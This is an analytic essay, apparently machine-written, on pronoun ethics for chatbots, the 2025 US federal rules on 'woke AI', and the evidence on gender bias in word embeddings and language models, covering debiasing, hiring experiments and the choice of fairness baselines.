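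Repeated misgendering can lead to anxiety, depression and chronic health problems for Laura. If other people's descriptions of her always prevail, she has no part in shaping the language for her own life, and she may lose confidence that her plans are worth pursuing. An identity card that misgenders her as "male" forces her to explain herself to police officers and insurers, some of whom may discriminate against her.

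Suppose Laura has her prostate examined and the doctor calls her "he". If she objects, she is making a moral claim about how people should address her, not disputing her anatomy. Kapusta argues that medical expertise gives the doctor no authority over that claim. Experts' categories have also done harm before, as when psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a disorder until gay people and their allies contested it. Following the majority would not help either, because the majority may be prejudiced.

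Kapusta proposes that a definition of "woman" is unacceptable from a transgender standpoint if its universal adoption, in law as well as in conversation, would harm or oppress some group of transgender women. This test also rules out a compromise proposed by the philosopher John Corvino, who separated the question of Laura's gender from what to call her. Calling her a woman while believing that she isn't one would be "a pitying concession". The same complaint applies to Byrne's courtesy pronouns.

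The argument is about which definitions are acceptable, and Kapusta explicitly sets aside the question of what makes someone a woman. A defender of the sex-based view could accept every harm on the list and still think the definition is true. The test also covers only one group's interests, so it can't settle a conflict with another group's. Byrne describes such a conflict in the case of Maria MacLachlan, who gave evidence in a London court against a transgender woman who had assaulted her. The judge told MacLachlan to say "she" or "the defendant", but MacLachlan kept reverting to "he", and the judge reportedly cited her "bad grace" as one reason for refusing her compensation. Since December 2021, guidance for judges in England and Wales has recognised that victims may understandably use pronouns that match an attacker's sex.

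### Whether anyone has to use another person's pronouns

In 2015 the Australian politician Mark Latham publicly called Catherine McGregor, a transgender military officer, "he". Dembroff and Wodak (2018), in *He/She/They/Ze*, argue that this wronged her for four reasons:

1. It expressed disrespect for her and for other transgender women.
2. It implied that others may exclude her from places and opportunities meant for women.
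3. It made her conduct harder to understand, since people interpret what someone does partly through expectations about their gender.
4. It reinforced the ideas behind the other three.

They think that enough of these reasons also apply to calling a non-binary person "he" or "she".

However, Dembroff and Wodak reject the common view that people have a general duty to affirm someone's gender by using the matching pronoun, and accept only a duty not to deny it. Calling McGregor "Catherine" or "Group Captain" is acceptable, although neither affirms that she is a woman. Finnish has one pronoun for everyone, and Finnish speakers don't wrong anybody by using it. English speakers don't affirm people's religions with special pronouns either. Dembroff and Wodak therefore largely agree with the critics that nobody is bound to use another person's chosen pronouns. The dispute is mainly about whether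 someone may use the opposite ones.

Byrne answers the first three reasons. Conveying that Tom is female need not be disrespectful if it is true and relevant to a private conversation. It doesn't imply that Tom should stay out of the men's bathroom, since people apply such rules flexibly and boys, who aren't men, use it too. Tom's behaviour also still makes sense, just as a tourist's bow does in a country where only locals are expected to bow.

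These replies show that a pronoun doesn't logically imply exclusion. They are less convincing about what listeners will infer, particularly from a public remark like Latham's. They also offer little support for a chatbot that calls Tom "she". Byrne's example depends on friends who know Tom's history, keep it private and have a reason to discuss his sex. A chatbot usually can't tell who will read its answer, and it may disclose something the reader didn't know.

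The legal version of the objection concerns compelled speech. New York City requires employers to use the name, pronouns and title that a person identifies with, and its official guidance gives "ze/hir" as an example. Byrne compares this to forcing someone who believes only that Ampleforth is at the door to add that Ampleforth is a doctor. The comparison is stronger against rules that demand a particular pronoun than against rules that only forbid the opposite one, since those would still let the speaker use a name.

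The argument that such a rule violates conscience applies to the people who make and use software, since software has no conscience. A writing assistant that changes a user's "he" to "she" without asking makes the user say something they didn't choose to say. The same objection applies to a program that corrects a user's "xe" to "he".

### The proposal to call everyone "they"

Dembroff and Wodak also argue that English speakers should eventually stop using "he" and "she" for anyone. They say keeping the two pronouns leaves only bad options for non-binary people. If all non-binary people share a third pronoun, women and men have specific pronouns while everyone else gets a catch-all. If each identity gets its own pronoun, speakers have too many to learn. New York City already recognised 31 gender identities when Dembroff and Wodak were writing, and English very rarely adopts a new pronoun.

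Gendered pronouns also force people to reveal private information. In one example, a gay man mentions a holiday with his partner, and a colleague asks whether "she" is looking forward to it. He must either come out or mislead the colleague. Finally, constantly referring to gender suggests that gender is always relevant. Dembroff and Wodak ask readers to imagine a language that used "fee" for thin people and "fum" for fat people, in which a report on a novelist would have to read "Fum won the Booker Prize twice".

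The weakest part of the objection is the evidence that gendered pronouns encourage rigid beliefs about gender. Children who speak Hebrew, which marks gender heavily, learn their own gender earlier than children who speak English or Finnish. But this is a correlation, and the countries where these children live differ in many other ways. Dembroff and Wodak concede that the evidence is inconclusive and that there is sexism among speakers of Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns.

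Byrne considers the reform unrealistic. Sweden's neutral pronoun *hen* entered the official dictionary in 2015, but by 2019 the Swedish press used it only about once for every 122 uses of the gendered pronouns. Byrne also opposes the growing use of "they" for non-binary people, because if people who don't fit gender stereotypes take up "they", then "she" and "he" may become more closely tied to those stereotypes. This prediction has no direct evidence behind it, and the argument wouldn't apply if everyone were called "they".

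The transition would create another problem. Julia Serano, a transgender writer who goes by "she", objects to people who call transgender people "ze" but never do the same to cisgender people. Dembroff and Wodak take this objection seriously and advise speakers to begin with people who aren't vulnerable, including themselves. They later joined the sociologists behind a similar proposal to write *We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns ... Eventually* (Saguy, Williams and colleagues). A chatbot that switched to "they" for everyone now would do so sooner than that paper proposes. It would also use "they" for people who use only "he" or only "she", as about a third of the transgender and non-binary young people in the Trevor Project's survey did.

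### Whether a chatbot can be neutral

The argument for neutrality applies whoever is right about the word "woman". One company's chatbot may answer millions of people who disagree about what the word means. If the developer trains it to present one answer as settled, the company gains an influence over public opinion that no single columnist or teacher has, and users may not notice. Someone who wanted chatbots to respect gender identity would have the same reason to worry if a company with the opposite view dominated the market.

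A chatbot can answer direct questions neutrally. If asked whether transgender women are women, it can explain that the answer depends partly on whether "woman" names a sex, a social position or an identity, and give the main arguments. It can also state facts that all sides accept, such as that McGregor is a transgender woman whom officials recorded as male at birth.

A request for a short biography of McGregor is harder, because an ordinary English biography needs pronouns. To someone who holds the sex-based view, "she" may look like a concession to gender identity. "He" denies McGregor's identity outright. Using "they" as a compromise suggests that McGregor is neither a woman nor a man if everyone else in the text is "he" or "she".

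However, "she" is less partisan than "he" because more people can accept it without giving up their beliefs. A reader who thinks McGregor is a woman can accept "she" as accurate, and a reader who thinks otherwise can accept it as a courtesy, just as Byrne uses "he" for Tom. Someone who believes McGregor is a woman has no similar reason to accept "he". Still, "she" isn't neutral for everyone. The feminist Sheila Jeffreys, whom Byrne quotes, considers the female pronoun an honorific that women have earned by surviving subordination as a sex. The philosopher Kathleen Stock uses courtesy pronouns by default but refuses them to transgender women who assault women.

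### The US rules on "woke AI"

In the United States, both the sex-based view and the demand for neutrality have become federal policy. The White House's executive order *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism* (20 January 2025) accuses "ideologues" of denying the biological reality of sex and defines women, for federal purposes, as adult human females. An order on AI procurement followed on 23 July 2025.

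The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful about facts and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts or can readily see them. The order covers only federal purchases.

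Its own wording is not neutral about gender. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) an ideological dogma and lists "transgenderism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. One of its examples is a model's answer that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The answer shows poor moral reasoning, but it does little to settle the dispute over gender identity, because hardly anyone involved would defend it. Dembroff and Wodak explicitly allow stronger reasons to override the duties they propose.

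The guidance for agencies is more restrained. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, repeats the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI". It doesn't mention gender or pronouns. Agencies must ask vendors for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which summarises such matters as training, risks and test results
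- resources that help users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more information can request details such as system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) or bias test results. Contracts should also let the agency terminate them if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the guidance doesn't prohibit any particular model. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The rules could still influence products outside government, because the US government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services.

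None of this establishes what a model should call McGregor. Under the July order, a developer could satisfy the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing that it instructs its model to use people's stated pronouns. But the disclosure option does not apply to truth-seeking. An official who applied the January definition strictly might argue that calling McGregor a woman is false. Another might regard "she" as ordinary usage that makes no factual claim about sex. The guidance gives agencies no rule for choosing between these readings, so a cautious vendor might avoid the subject.

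Agencies were still putting the policy into practice in 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff instructions in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and then revised it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revised clause would require contractors to ensure that a language model is "developed and monitored" according to the principles. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The December guidance runs until 11 December 2027 unless the budget office changes that date.

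### Using the name instead

The obvious way to avoid the choice is to use names instead of pronouns, which Dembroff and Wodak could accept, as could many of their opponents. This works well in a short text such as "McGregor joined the military and later wrote about cricket", which needs no pronoun.

Repeating a name soon becomes awkward in longer texts, as in "Alex hurt Alex's wrist when Alex fell." It can also change the meaning. "Only Alex thinks she will win" can mean that none of the other competitors expects to win, while "Only Alex thinks Alex will win" means that nobody else expects Alex to win. A program that replaced every pronoun with a name would therefore introduce errors as well as repetition. A name also can't replace the pronoun in "Every applicant must bring their passport", though even Byrne accepts singular "they" in such sentences.

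Avoiding pronouns more for some people than for others is a more serious problem. Suppose a chatbot writes biographies of 50 transgender and 50 cisgender people, and uses six pronouns per hundred words for the cisgender people but only one for the transgender people. Each biography might look neutral by itself, but the chatbot is treating transgender people as a special case, which is Serano's complaint about "ze". Developers can test for this by making the same request about both groups and counting the pronouns. If they want the chatbot to avoid pronouns, it has to do so for everyone.

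A mixed policy is more practical for most purposes. A system can use a person's own pronouns when it knows them, and a name or "they" when it doesn't. It can leave the user's wording alone unless the user asks for changes. Quotations should keep their original wording, because a system that changed MacLachlan's "he" to "she" inside quotation marks when summarising her evidence would misreport what a witness said in court.

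## Do bias scores show that anyone is harmed?

Most tests of a language system end in a number, such as a WEAT effect size or the gap in accuracy between "he" and "she". People can accept the number and still disagree about whether anyone is worse off. Blodgett and colleagues found that researchers seldom checked. They read 146 papers on bias in NLP from before May 2020 and sorted them twice, by the problem that motivated the work and by the problem that the proposed method measured or reduced. Many papers fit several categories:

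| Category | Papers with this motive | Papers with a matching method |
|---|---|---|
| Representational harms apart from stereotypes | 52 | 43 |
| Stereotypes | 50 | 58 |
| Suspect links between a system's behaviour and a group's way of writing | 47 | 42 |
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Unclear or missing motive | 23 | 0 |

Thirty papers cited allocational harms, such as lost jobs, as a reason for the work, but only four included a technique for measuring or reducing them. Papers on word embeddings were especially likely to cite an imagined later effect, usually on résumé screening, and then measure only the embedding.

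Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. The term "racial bias", for example, had been used for both embeddings that put African American names near unpleasant words and filters that rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. The filter harms the people who wrote the tweets, but it is much less clear whom the embedding harms.

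A statement that meets their demand might be: "This program ranks women below equally qualified men for engineering jobs. The women lose interviews as a result, which is unfair because gender has no bearing on the work." A critic can dispute the ranking, the lost interviews or the judgement of unfairness separately. If a paper reports only that "the WEAT effect size is 1.8", a critic can dispute only the measurement.

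### What debiasing left behind

A bias score can also fall when the embedding has changed little. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had debiased by removing its gender direction. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men and the 500 most towards women, leaving out words like "mother". A program then sorted the 1,000 words into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the words' original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing and about 50% expected from random sorting. For an embedding that other researchers had debiased during training, the figure was 85.6%.

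The algebra explains why. The similarity of two words, each of length 1, has two parts:

$$\vec{w}\cdot\vec{u} = (\vec{w}\cdot g)(\vec{u}\cdot g) + \text{similarity in everything else}$$

Neutralising removes only the part of a word's vector that lies along the gender direction $g$. Suppose two words have a similarity of 0.50 and each has a gender component of 0.3, so that gender contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the similarity. Removing the gender components and stretching both vectors back to length 1 leaves a similarity of 0.45. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

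Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the debiased words, and it predicted with 89% accuracy whether 4,000 others had leaned male or female before debiasing. They warn that a résumé program could learn from past hiring decisions to prefer wording typical of men, even if it ignored explicit references to gender. They did not build such a program, and they tested the words with the strongest lean, where the pattern is easiest to find. Their experiments show that a low bias score does not prove a stereotype is gone, but whether what remains affects anyone depends on how a system uses it.

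### Scores inside a model and behaviour in use

If scores like WEAT predict harm, systems built on a more biased embedding should behave worse. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) by making embeddings more or less biased. For each version, they trained a new coreference resolution or hate speech detection system and compared the embedding's WEAT score with the system's gap in performance between groups.

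"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" found no consistent correlation between WEAT scores and bias in applications across tasks, languages and types of embedding. WEAT predicted coreference bias moderately well with word2vec embeddings but not with fastText. In some of the hate speech experiments, the correlation was negative, so a better WEAT score tended to go with a larger performance gap between groups. The paper advises researchers to test applications directly instead of using WEAT to judge debiasing methods.

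Later work partly supports the scores. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison using the same words in both tests. The internal scores then had moderate to high correlations with bias on WinoBias, but still little or none with bias in hate speech detection. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 produced a gap of about 10 points on WinoBias. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took an internal measure that had correlated strongly with behaviour and computed it on a different dataset, where it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in behaviour. An internal score seems to predict behaviour mainly when both tests use the same material, which limits its value for uses that nobody has tested.

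The evidence on language models is also mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports weak links in studies where researchers retrained a model for a task, and stronger links where they only gave it instructions. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that a model's gender biases about occupations kept their direction when researchers adapted it in different ways.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared associations with decisions in eight recent models, using social class instead of gender. The models first estimated how likely people with certain Chilean surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. Seven of the eight gave significantly higher estimates for elite surnames than for common ones, and for Gemini 3.6 Flash the difference was 62 percentage points. The models then scored otherwise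 identical candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Surnames made almost no difference to most models' scores, including Gemini's.

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study can't show that the two are unrelated. But it does show that a model's associations can be strongly stereotyped without its decisions reflecting the stereotype, at least when the model is given better evidence about the candidate.

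### Experiments on screening job applicants

Researchers have increasingly tested the decisions that models make. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) modelled their experiment on a well-known field study in which economists sent fictitious applications to large US companies. Gao and colleagues gave language models about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, each with pairs of fictitious candidates who differed only in name. The models answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each of 13 models judged 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman.

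GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. It accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and the other two showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that developers' later training to make models behave acceptably may have reversed the earlier bias. They regard a preference in either direction as unfair.

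*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) found a gender difference in the same direction in "decision models", which companies sell as ready-made components for sorting and approving cases. The study asked six of these models 70 yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a visa, and varied the person's age, race and gender. Five models gave women a significantly higher probability of the favourable answer than men, by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. The same five favoured non-binary people over men by about as much or more.

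A small shift in probability can change many decisions or almost none. If a model puts the chance of "yes" at 90% for a man and 91% for a woman, it approves both. In Havinga's test, changing a man to a woman altered only 1% to 3.5% of answers, nearly all of them cases where the model's confidence was low. But when the input contains little other relevant information, a small difference in probability can decide every case. One model, asked who wrote a child's phrase that contained no clue to gender, gave "girl" an average probability of 59% against "boy". When it chose one of the two, it chose "girl" 89% of the time.

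The direction of bias can also reverse within a single hiring task. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, three separate questions about the same résumés. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and they generally rated women as better qualified. Yet five of the seven recommended lower pay for women. The pay gap averaged under 3 cents on the dollar across industries. Asking the models to be fair, or to explain their reasoning, did not reliably reduce the differences.

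*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study in which job advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT adopted the same emphasis when it assessed candidates. Gao and colleagues gave their models only the firm, job title, location and date, so their results may not apply to full advertisements.

### Replies to wording that women use more

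In hiring experiments, the model assesses someone named in the prompt. A system could also treat its users differently depending on how they write. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026), a Johns Hopkins University study, tested this with 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters.

Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two ways. The first version used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing and speech: hedges like "maybe", tag questions like "isn't it?", words like "we" and "our", and adjectives like "lovely". The second was direct and used "I". They then compared how four models, including GPT-4, replied to the two versions. The first version tended to get replies with shorter words and a lower reading level. Those replies were also less formal for all three kinds of document.

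Copying the user's style does not fully explain the models' replies. The complexity of the request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply, and often far less. One set of requests was many times more polite than the other, but the replies to it were no more polite. Signing off with a typical man's or woman's name had no significant effect, so a developer who tested only names would have missed the difference.

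It is less clear that the plainer replies are worse. Formality can help in a job application, but an email may be better if it is easier to read. One pair of requests consisted of a direct request for an email and a version beginning "Let's compose an email together". The model answered the second by offering to help and suggesting a structure, which is a reasonable response to an invitation to collaborate. No employer or colleague judged the finished documents. Volunteers also rated the rewritten requests less realistic than real ones, at 3.84 out of 5 against 4.37. Men who hedge would get the same replies, so the burden falls more heavily on women only to the extent that they hedge more often.

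### Harsher replies to men

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, tested how language models respond to people who describe their own bad behaviour. Their benchmark, GAMA-Bench, has 1,298 scenarios, each with one version that begins "I am a man" and another that begins "I am a woman". In one scenario, the writer has spent money meant for a shared beehive's winter sugar and asks whether their reaction was reasonable. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the replies on measures such as condemning words, empathy and whether they blamed only the writer.

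All ten models gave harsher replies to men in scenarios about couples. On average, the score for placing full blame on the writer was 23 percentage points higher for men, and replies to men had 3.3 more condemning words. Replies to women showed more empathy. When GPT-5.4 was used as the scorer, 97.5% of the comparisons went in the same direction, and human readers mostly agreed with the scores on a sample of 200 pairs.

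The scenarios about couples change the gender of both the writer and the partner, since the man has wronged a girlfriend and the woman a boyfriend. The models could be harsher on men, more protective of women, or both. The scenarios about public conflicts change only the writer's gender, which separates the two explanations. There the gap in full blame shrank to about 6 points, and the models rated the situation almost equally serious for men and women. The models therefore seem to be harsher on men, but by much less than the first result suggests, unless couples' conflicts bring out a bias that public ones do not.

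Results from moral dilemmas suggest that the victim's gender affects how language models judge harm. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether abusing or torturing a man or a woman would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Six models found abusing a man significantly more acceptable than abusing a woman, and none showed the reverse. GPT-5.5 gave average ratings of 6.10 for a man and 1.04 for a woman on a scale from 1 to 7.

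### Why a model has no single gender bias

Bolzoni and Capraro also asked the same models to imagine the author of a child's phrase, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman figure. They scored each answer from 0, if the author fitted the stereotype, to 1, if the author was of the opposite gender, with 0.5 for a non-binary author. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Masculine phrases, distance from stereotype | Feminine phrases, distance from stereotype | Torturing a woman, acceptability (1–7) | Torturing a man, acceptability (1–7) |
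|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01 | 0.31 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.04 | 0.32 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Mistral's model was more likely to attribute a Superman figure to a girl than a doll to a boy. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, but both models rated torturing a man as more acceptable than torturing a woman. GPT-5.5 treated the two kinds of phrase alike but had the largest gap on torture. DeepSeek's model had no gap on torture only because it rated torturing anyone as acceptable, so equal treatment doesn't guarantee good judgement.

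"GPT-5.5's gender bias" therefore has no definite meaning until someone names the task, the measure and the prompt. Averaging results into one figure would make the problem worse, because a model that favours women by two points in interviews and men by two points in pay would average zero despite treating them unequally in both. A company also can't rely on a test of another company's model, or of an earlier version of the model it uses.

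A single cause could still produce some of these opposite results. Psychologists use the term "benevolent sexism" for attitudes that are warm towards women but treat them as needing protection. A model that reproduced such attitudes might give answers that excuse women's misconduct and object more to violence against them, but still offer them lower pay. This is speculative, and it doesn't explain why Mistral's and Gemini's models give different results on children's toys.

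Women are also not always the group that loses in these results. On the fairness view, a preference for women in screening is as much a problem as GPT-3.5's preference for men. Havinga acknowledges that this kind of standard is a moral position. People also tend to protect women from harm, so a model could match human judgement exactly and still be biased by Havinga's definition.

### From a different output to a loss

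None of these experiments followed a real person who was harmed. A biased answer harms a job applicant only if an employer uses the system and acts on its answer, and the applicant does worse than they would have without it. The alternative is usually a human recruiter. If a company's recruiters favour men by three points, replacing them with software that favours men by two would leave women better off.

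Lawsuits don't yet provide the missing evidence of harm. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against women, Black applicants and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the claims are true. The finding that many language models favour women is also little help in judging them, since Workday's software may work quite differently.

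In the GAMA-Bench scenarios, it isn't obvious who is harmed. A man who gets a harsh reply may feel unfairly condemned, or he may apologise and repair the relationship. A gentle reply may make a woman feel understood, but her boyfriend may suffer if she keeps behaving the same way. To find out, researchers would need to follow what people do after reading the replies.

Blodgett and colleagues regard stereotyping as a harm in itself, so they would object to counting only losses in areas such as hiring. They argue that language helps to keep some groups below others, which is a good reason not to treat hiring as the only test. But a stereotype can demean people only if it reaches someone, as it can when people read a translation. Nobody reads an embedding's numbers, so a stereotype in them can't reach anyone until a system uses them.

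A score can even rise while the number of harmful outputs falls. Havinga gave the decision models questions about two people without the information needed to answer them. IBM's model named one of the two in 347 cases, and 76% of those answers followed a stereotype. Makers of decision models advise customers to act only on confident answers. Applying that filter left 212 answers. The stereotyped share rose to 85%, but the number of stereotyped answers fell from about 264 to about 180.

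Other scores mix the size of a difference with the certainty that it exists. Gerszberg and colleagues define bias as 1 minus the p-value, where the p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose a model accepts 20% of women and 21% of men. With 1,000 of each, the score is about 0.4. With 100,000 of each, it is almost 1, although the acceptance rates are the same.

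### The case for early warning

Defenders of bias testing can reply that testing should not wait for proof of harm. Since rejected applicants seldom find out how the software treated others, harm could continue for years before anyone proved it. Testing a model before release is a small burden by comparison. Engineers in other fields also fix faults that have not yet injured anyone.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because a warning is useful only if real problems tend to follow it. WEAT has a poor record here. It misses some problems, since an embedding with a score of 0 still produced a gap on WinoBias, and it predicts hate speech bias poorly. Abdullah X's results suggest that strong associations in newer models can also be false alarms. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT useful for describing the biases in human texts.

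Bias tests give better warnings when they resemble the model's actual use. If a recruiting program prefers one of two otherwise identical résumés, the employer knows which decision is at risk and can correct the program before rejecting anyone. Havinga recommends testing the exact version of the model that a company uses, with its own confidence threshold and several wordings of each question. By that standard, an employer would be justified in repairing a program that fails a matched-résumé test, but a high WEAT score is at most a reason to investigate further.

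### The field study that would settle it

A large randomised trial with real applicants could show whether screening software harms women or men. Employers that already use such software would randomly send half of their applications to it and the other half to recruiters who can't see its results. Applicants could choose to state their gender in records kept separate from their applications. Researchers would then compare interviews, job offers and starting pay.

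The experiment would test whether the gap between women's and men's interview rates differs between the two halves. Women and men may apply with different experience, so a gap within one half wouldn't prove discrimination. But random assignment makes the two halves alike on average, so a larger gap in the software half would be caused by the software. If a quarter of applicants normally get an interview, detecting a two-percentage-point change in the gap would take nearly 60,000 applicants by the usual statistical conventions. That is feasible for a group of large employers. The field study that inspired Gao and colleagues sent about 83,000 applications to 108 companies.

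The researchers could also have the software score a second copy of each application, with a different name and pronouns, and keep that score out of the hiring decision. This would show whether the software reacts to gender itself or to something correlated with it, such as career breaks. Sixty thousand applications might include only a few hundred from non-binary people, too few to detect a two-point change in their outcomes, so the second copies may be the only part of the trial with enough data on them.

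## When is an association a bias and when is it a fact?

Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the link between "nurse" and "she" from a word embedding but kept the analogy "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer", which they listed as gender-appropriate alongside "queen" and "king".

Hafner and colleagues object that this choice confuses bodies with the gender of words, as if nobody with ovaries could be called "he". A queen is a woman by definition, but some men and non-binary people also get ovarian cancer. This distinction fails if "woman" simply names a sex, as gender-critical writers hold.

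The researchers kept the link between ovarian cancer and women but removed the one between "nurse" and "she". Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because most people with ovarian cancer are women and so are about 90% of nurses in the US statistics that Zhao and colleagues used. If the link between "nurse" and "she" is a bias, the standard must be something other than who works as a nurse.

### Three baselines for one occupation

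Every claim of bias compares a system with a baseline, meaning what an unbiased system would do. The baseline could be equal numbers of women and men, their actual proportions in the world, or what people say about themselves.

Suppose a hospital asks a chatbot to write a short profile of each of its 100 nurses, 90 women who go by "she" and 10 men who go by "he". The table shows four ways the chatbot could choose pronouns. The results for random choices are averages.

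| How the chatbot chooses | Gap from equal numbers (points) | Gap from actual proportions (points) | Nurses with the right pronoun | Men with the right pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She" at random, half the time | 0 | 40 | 50 of 100 | 5 of 10 |
| "She" at random, 90% of the time | 40 | 0 | 82 of 100 | 1 of 10 |
| Always "she" | 50 | 10 | 90 of 100 | 0 of 10 |
| Each nurse's stated pronoun | 40 | 0 | 100 of 100 | 10 of 10 |

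Only the first chatbot is unbiased by the equal-numbers baseline, but it misgenders half the nurses. The second matches the workforce's gender ratio exactly but misgenders 18 people. The third misgenders fewer nurses than the second, but all of them are men. If two of the nurses went by "they", the first three chatbots would misgender both every time.

For profiles of real people, the right baseline is clearly their own account of their gender. For a question about what share of nurses are women, it is the actual share. Fiction is harder, because an invented nurse has no pronoun to look up and a story isn't a claim about the workforce. A writer might prefer equal numbers so that readers don't conclude that nursing is unsuitable for men. However, someone has to decide how many genders to count. Equal numbers of women, men and non-binary people would make a third of all fictional nurses non-binary,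 which few people would defend. Using actual proportions avoids that problem but repeats the present division of labour, including any part of it that results from discrimination.

### Stories and the US workforce

The occupational study by Gadhia and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline matters for a real model. They tested OLMo 3, an open language model, at four stages of training. The base model had only learned to predict text. Its developers then trained it on example answers, on preferences between pairs of answers, and on tasks whose answers a program can check.

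When the prompt didn't state the worker's gender, each round of training made the model more likely to write about a woman. Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after the first round, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise the share of women in the model's writing about a job from 50% to 76%, or from 10% to 26%. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, women made up a larger share of the workers the model wrote about than of workers in US labour statistics for 2025, and the gap widened with each round.

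Whether a rise in the share of women in a model's stories is an improvement depends on the baseline. Suppose women hold 20% of the posts in an occupation, and a model's stories about it go from 25% women to 45%. The model has become much fairer if the baseline is equal numbers, but much less accurate if the baseline is the labour statistics. With nurses, a similar rise moves the model away from both baselines.

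The ranking of occupations stayed stereotyped, with secretaries and nurses the most likely to be women and carpenters and mechanics the least. The example answers used in training don't explain the shift, since they contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly referred to men when they mentioned the 15 occupations. Gadhia and colleagues treat the labour statistics as a reference point and say they are not a target for models to match.

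Their other experiment has a less disputed baseline. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, the base model's stories about women were 0.23 standard deviations more varied in content than those about men. After further training, the stories about women were about half a standard deviation less varied than those about men. No fact about the workforce could justify writing more repetitive stories about women, so equality is the obvious standard.

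### Proportions differ between countries

Any comparison with "actual proportions" must also specify a place. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who most often does each of 22 jobs and household tasks in their country. Americans saw "secretary" as strongly female, while Indians saw it as more often male. A chatbot that always makes secretaries women would therefore match expectations in the United States but not in India.

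The researchers put the same questions to eight language models and also asked them to write scripts and other media about someone in each role. On direct questions, the five general-purpose models matched local opinion fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.81. The models' direct answers implied that about 44% of people across the roles were men, but in the media they wrote, the share was 66%. For cooks, the figures were 16% and 79%. These percentages are approximate because the researchers had to convert answers such as "most often done by men" into numbers.

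The shift towards men was small in India, Kenya and Nigeria when the prompts were in English. It was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but Hausa showed no effect. The researchers think the models are reproducing the pattern in film and television, where about three in four characters are men. OLMo 3's stories leaned towards women, but this doesn't conflict with the other result because those stories were in English and were compared with US statistics.

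When told to include balanced representation, the models often overcorrected and produced mostly women. The instruction also changed GPT-5.1's correlation with local opinion from 0.45 to −0.22. Kazemi and colleagues treat this drop as a drawback, but it is one only if models should match local opinion. A writer who made exactly half the characters in every role women would have no correlation with local opinion. The researchers acknowledge that a model that matches local opinion may reproduce patterns people are trying to change, while a balanced one imposes its developers' values. They conclude that the choice belongs to the people who deploy and govern the systems and to the communities affected.

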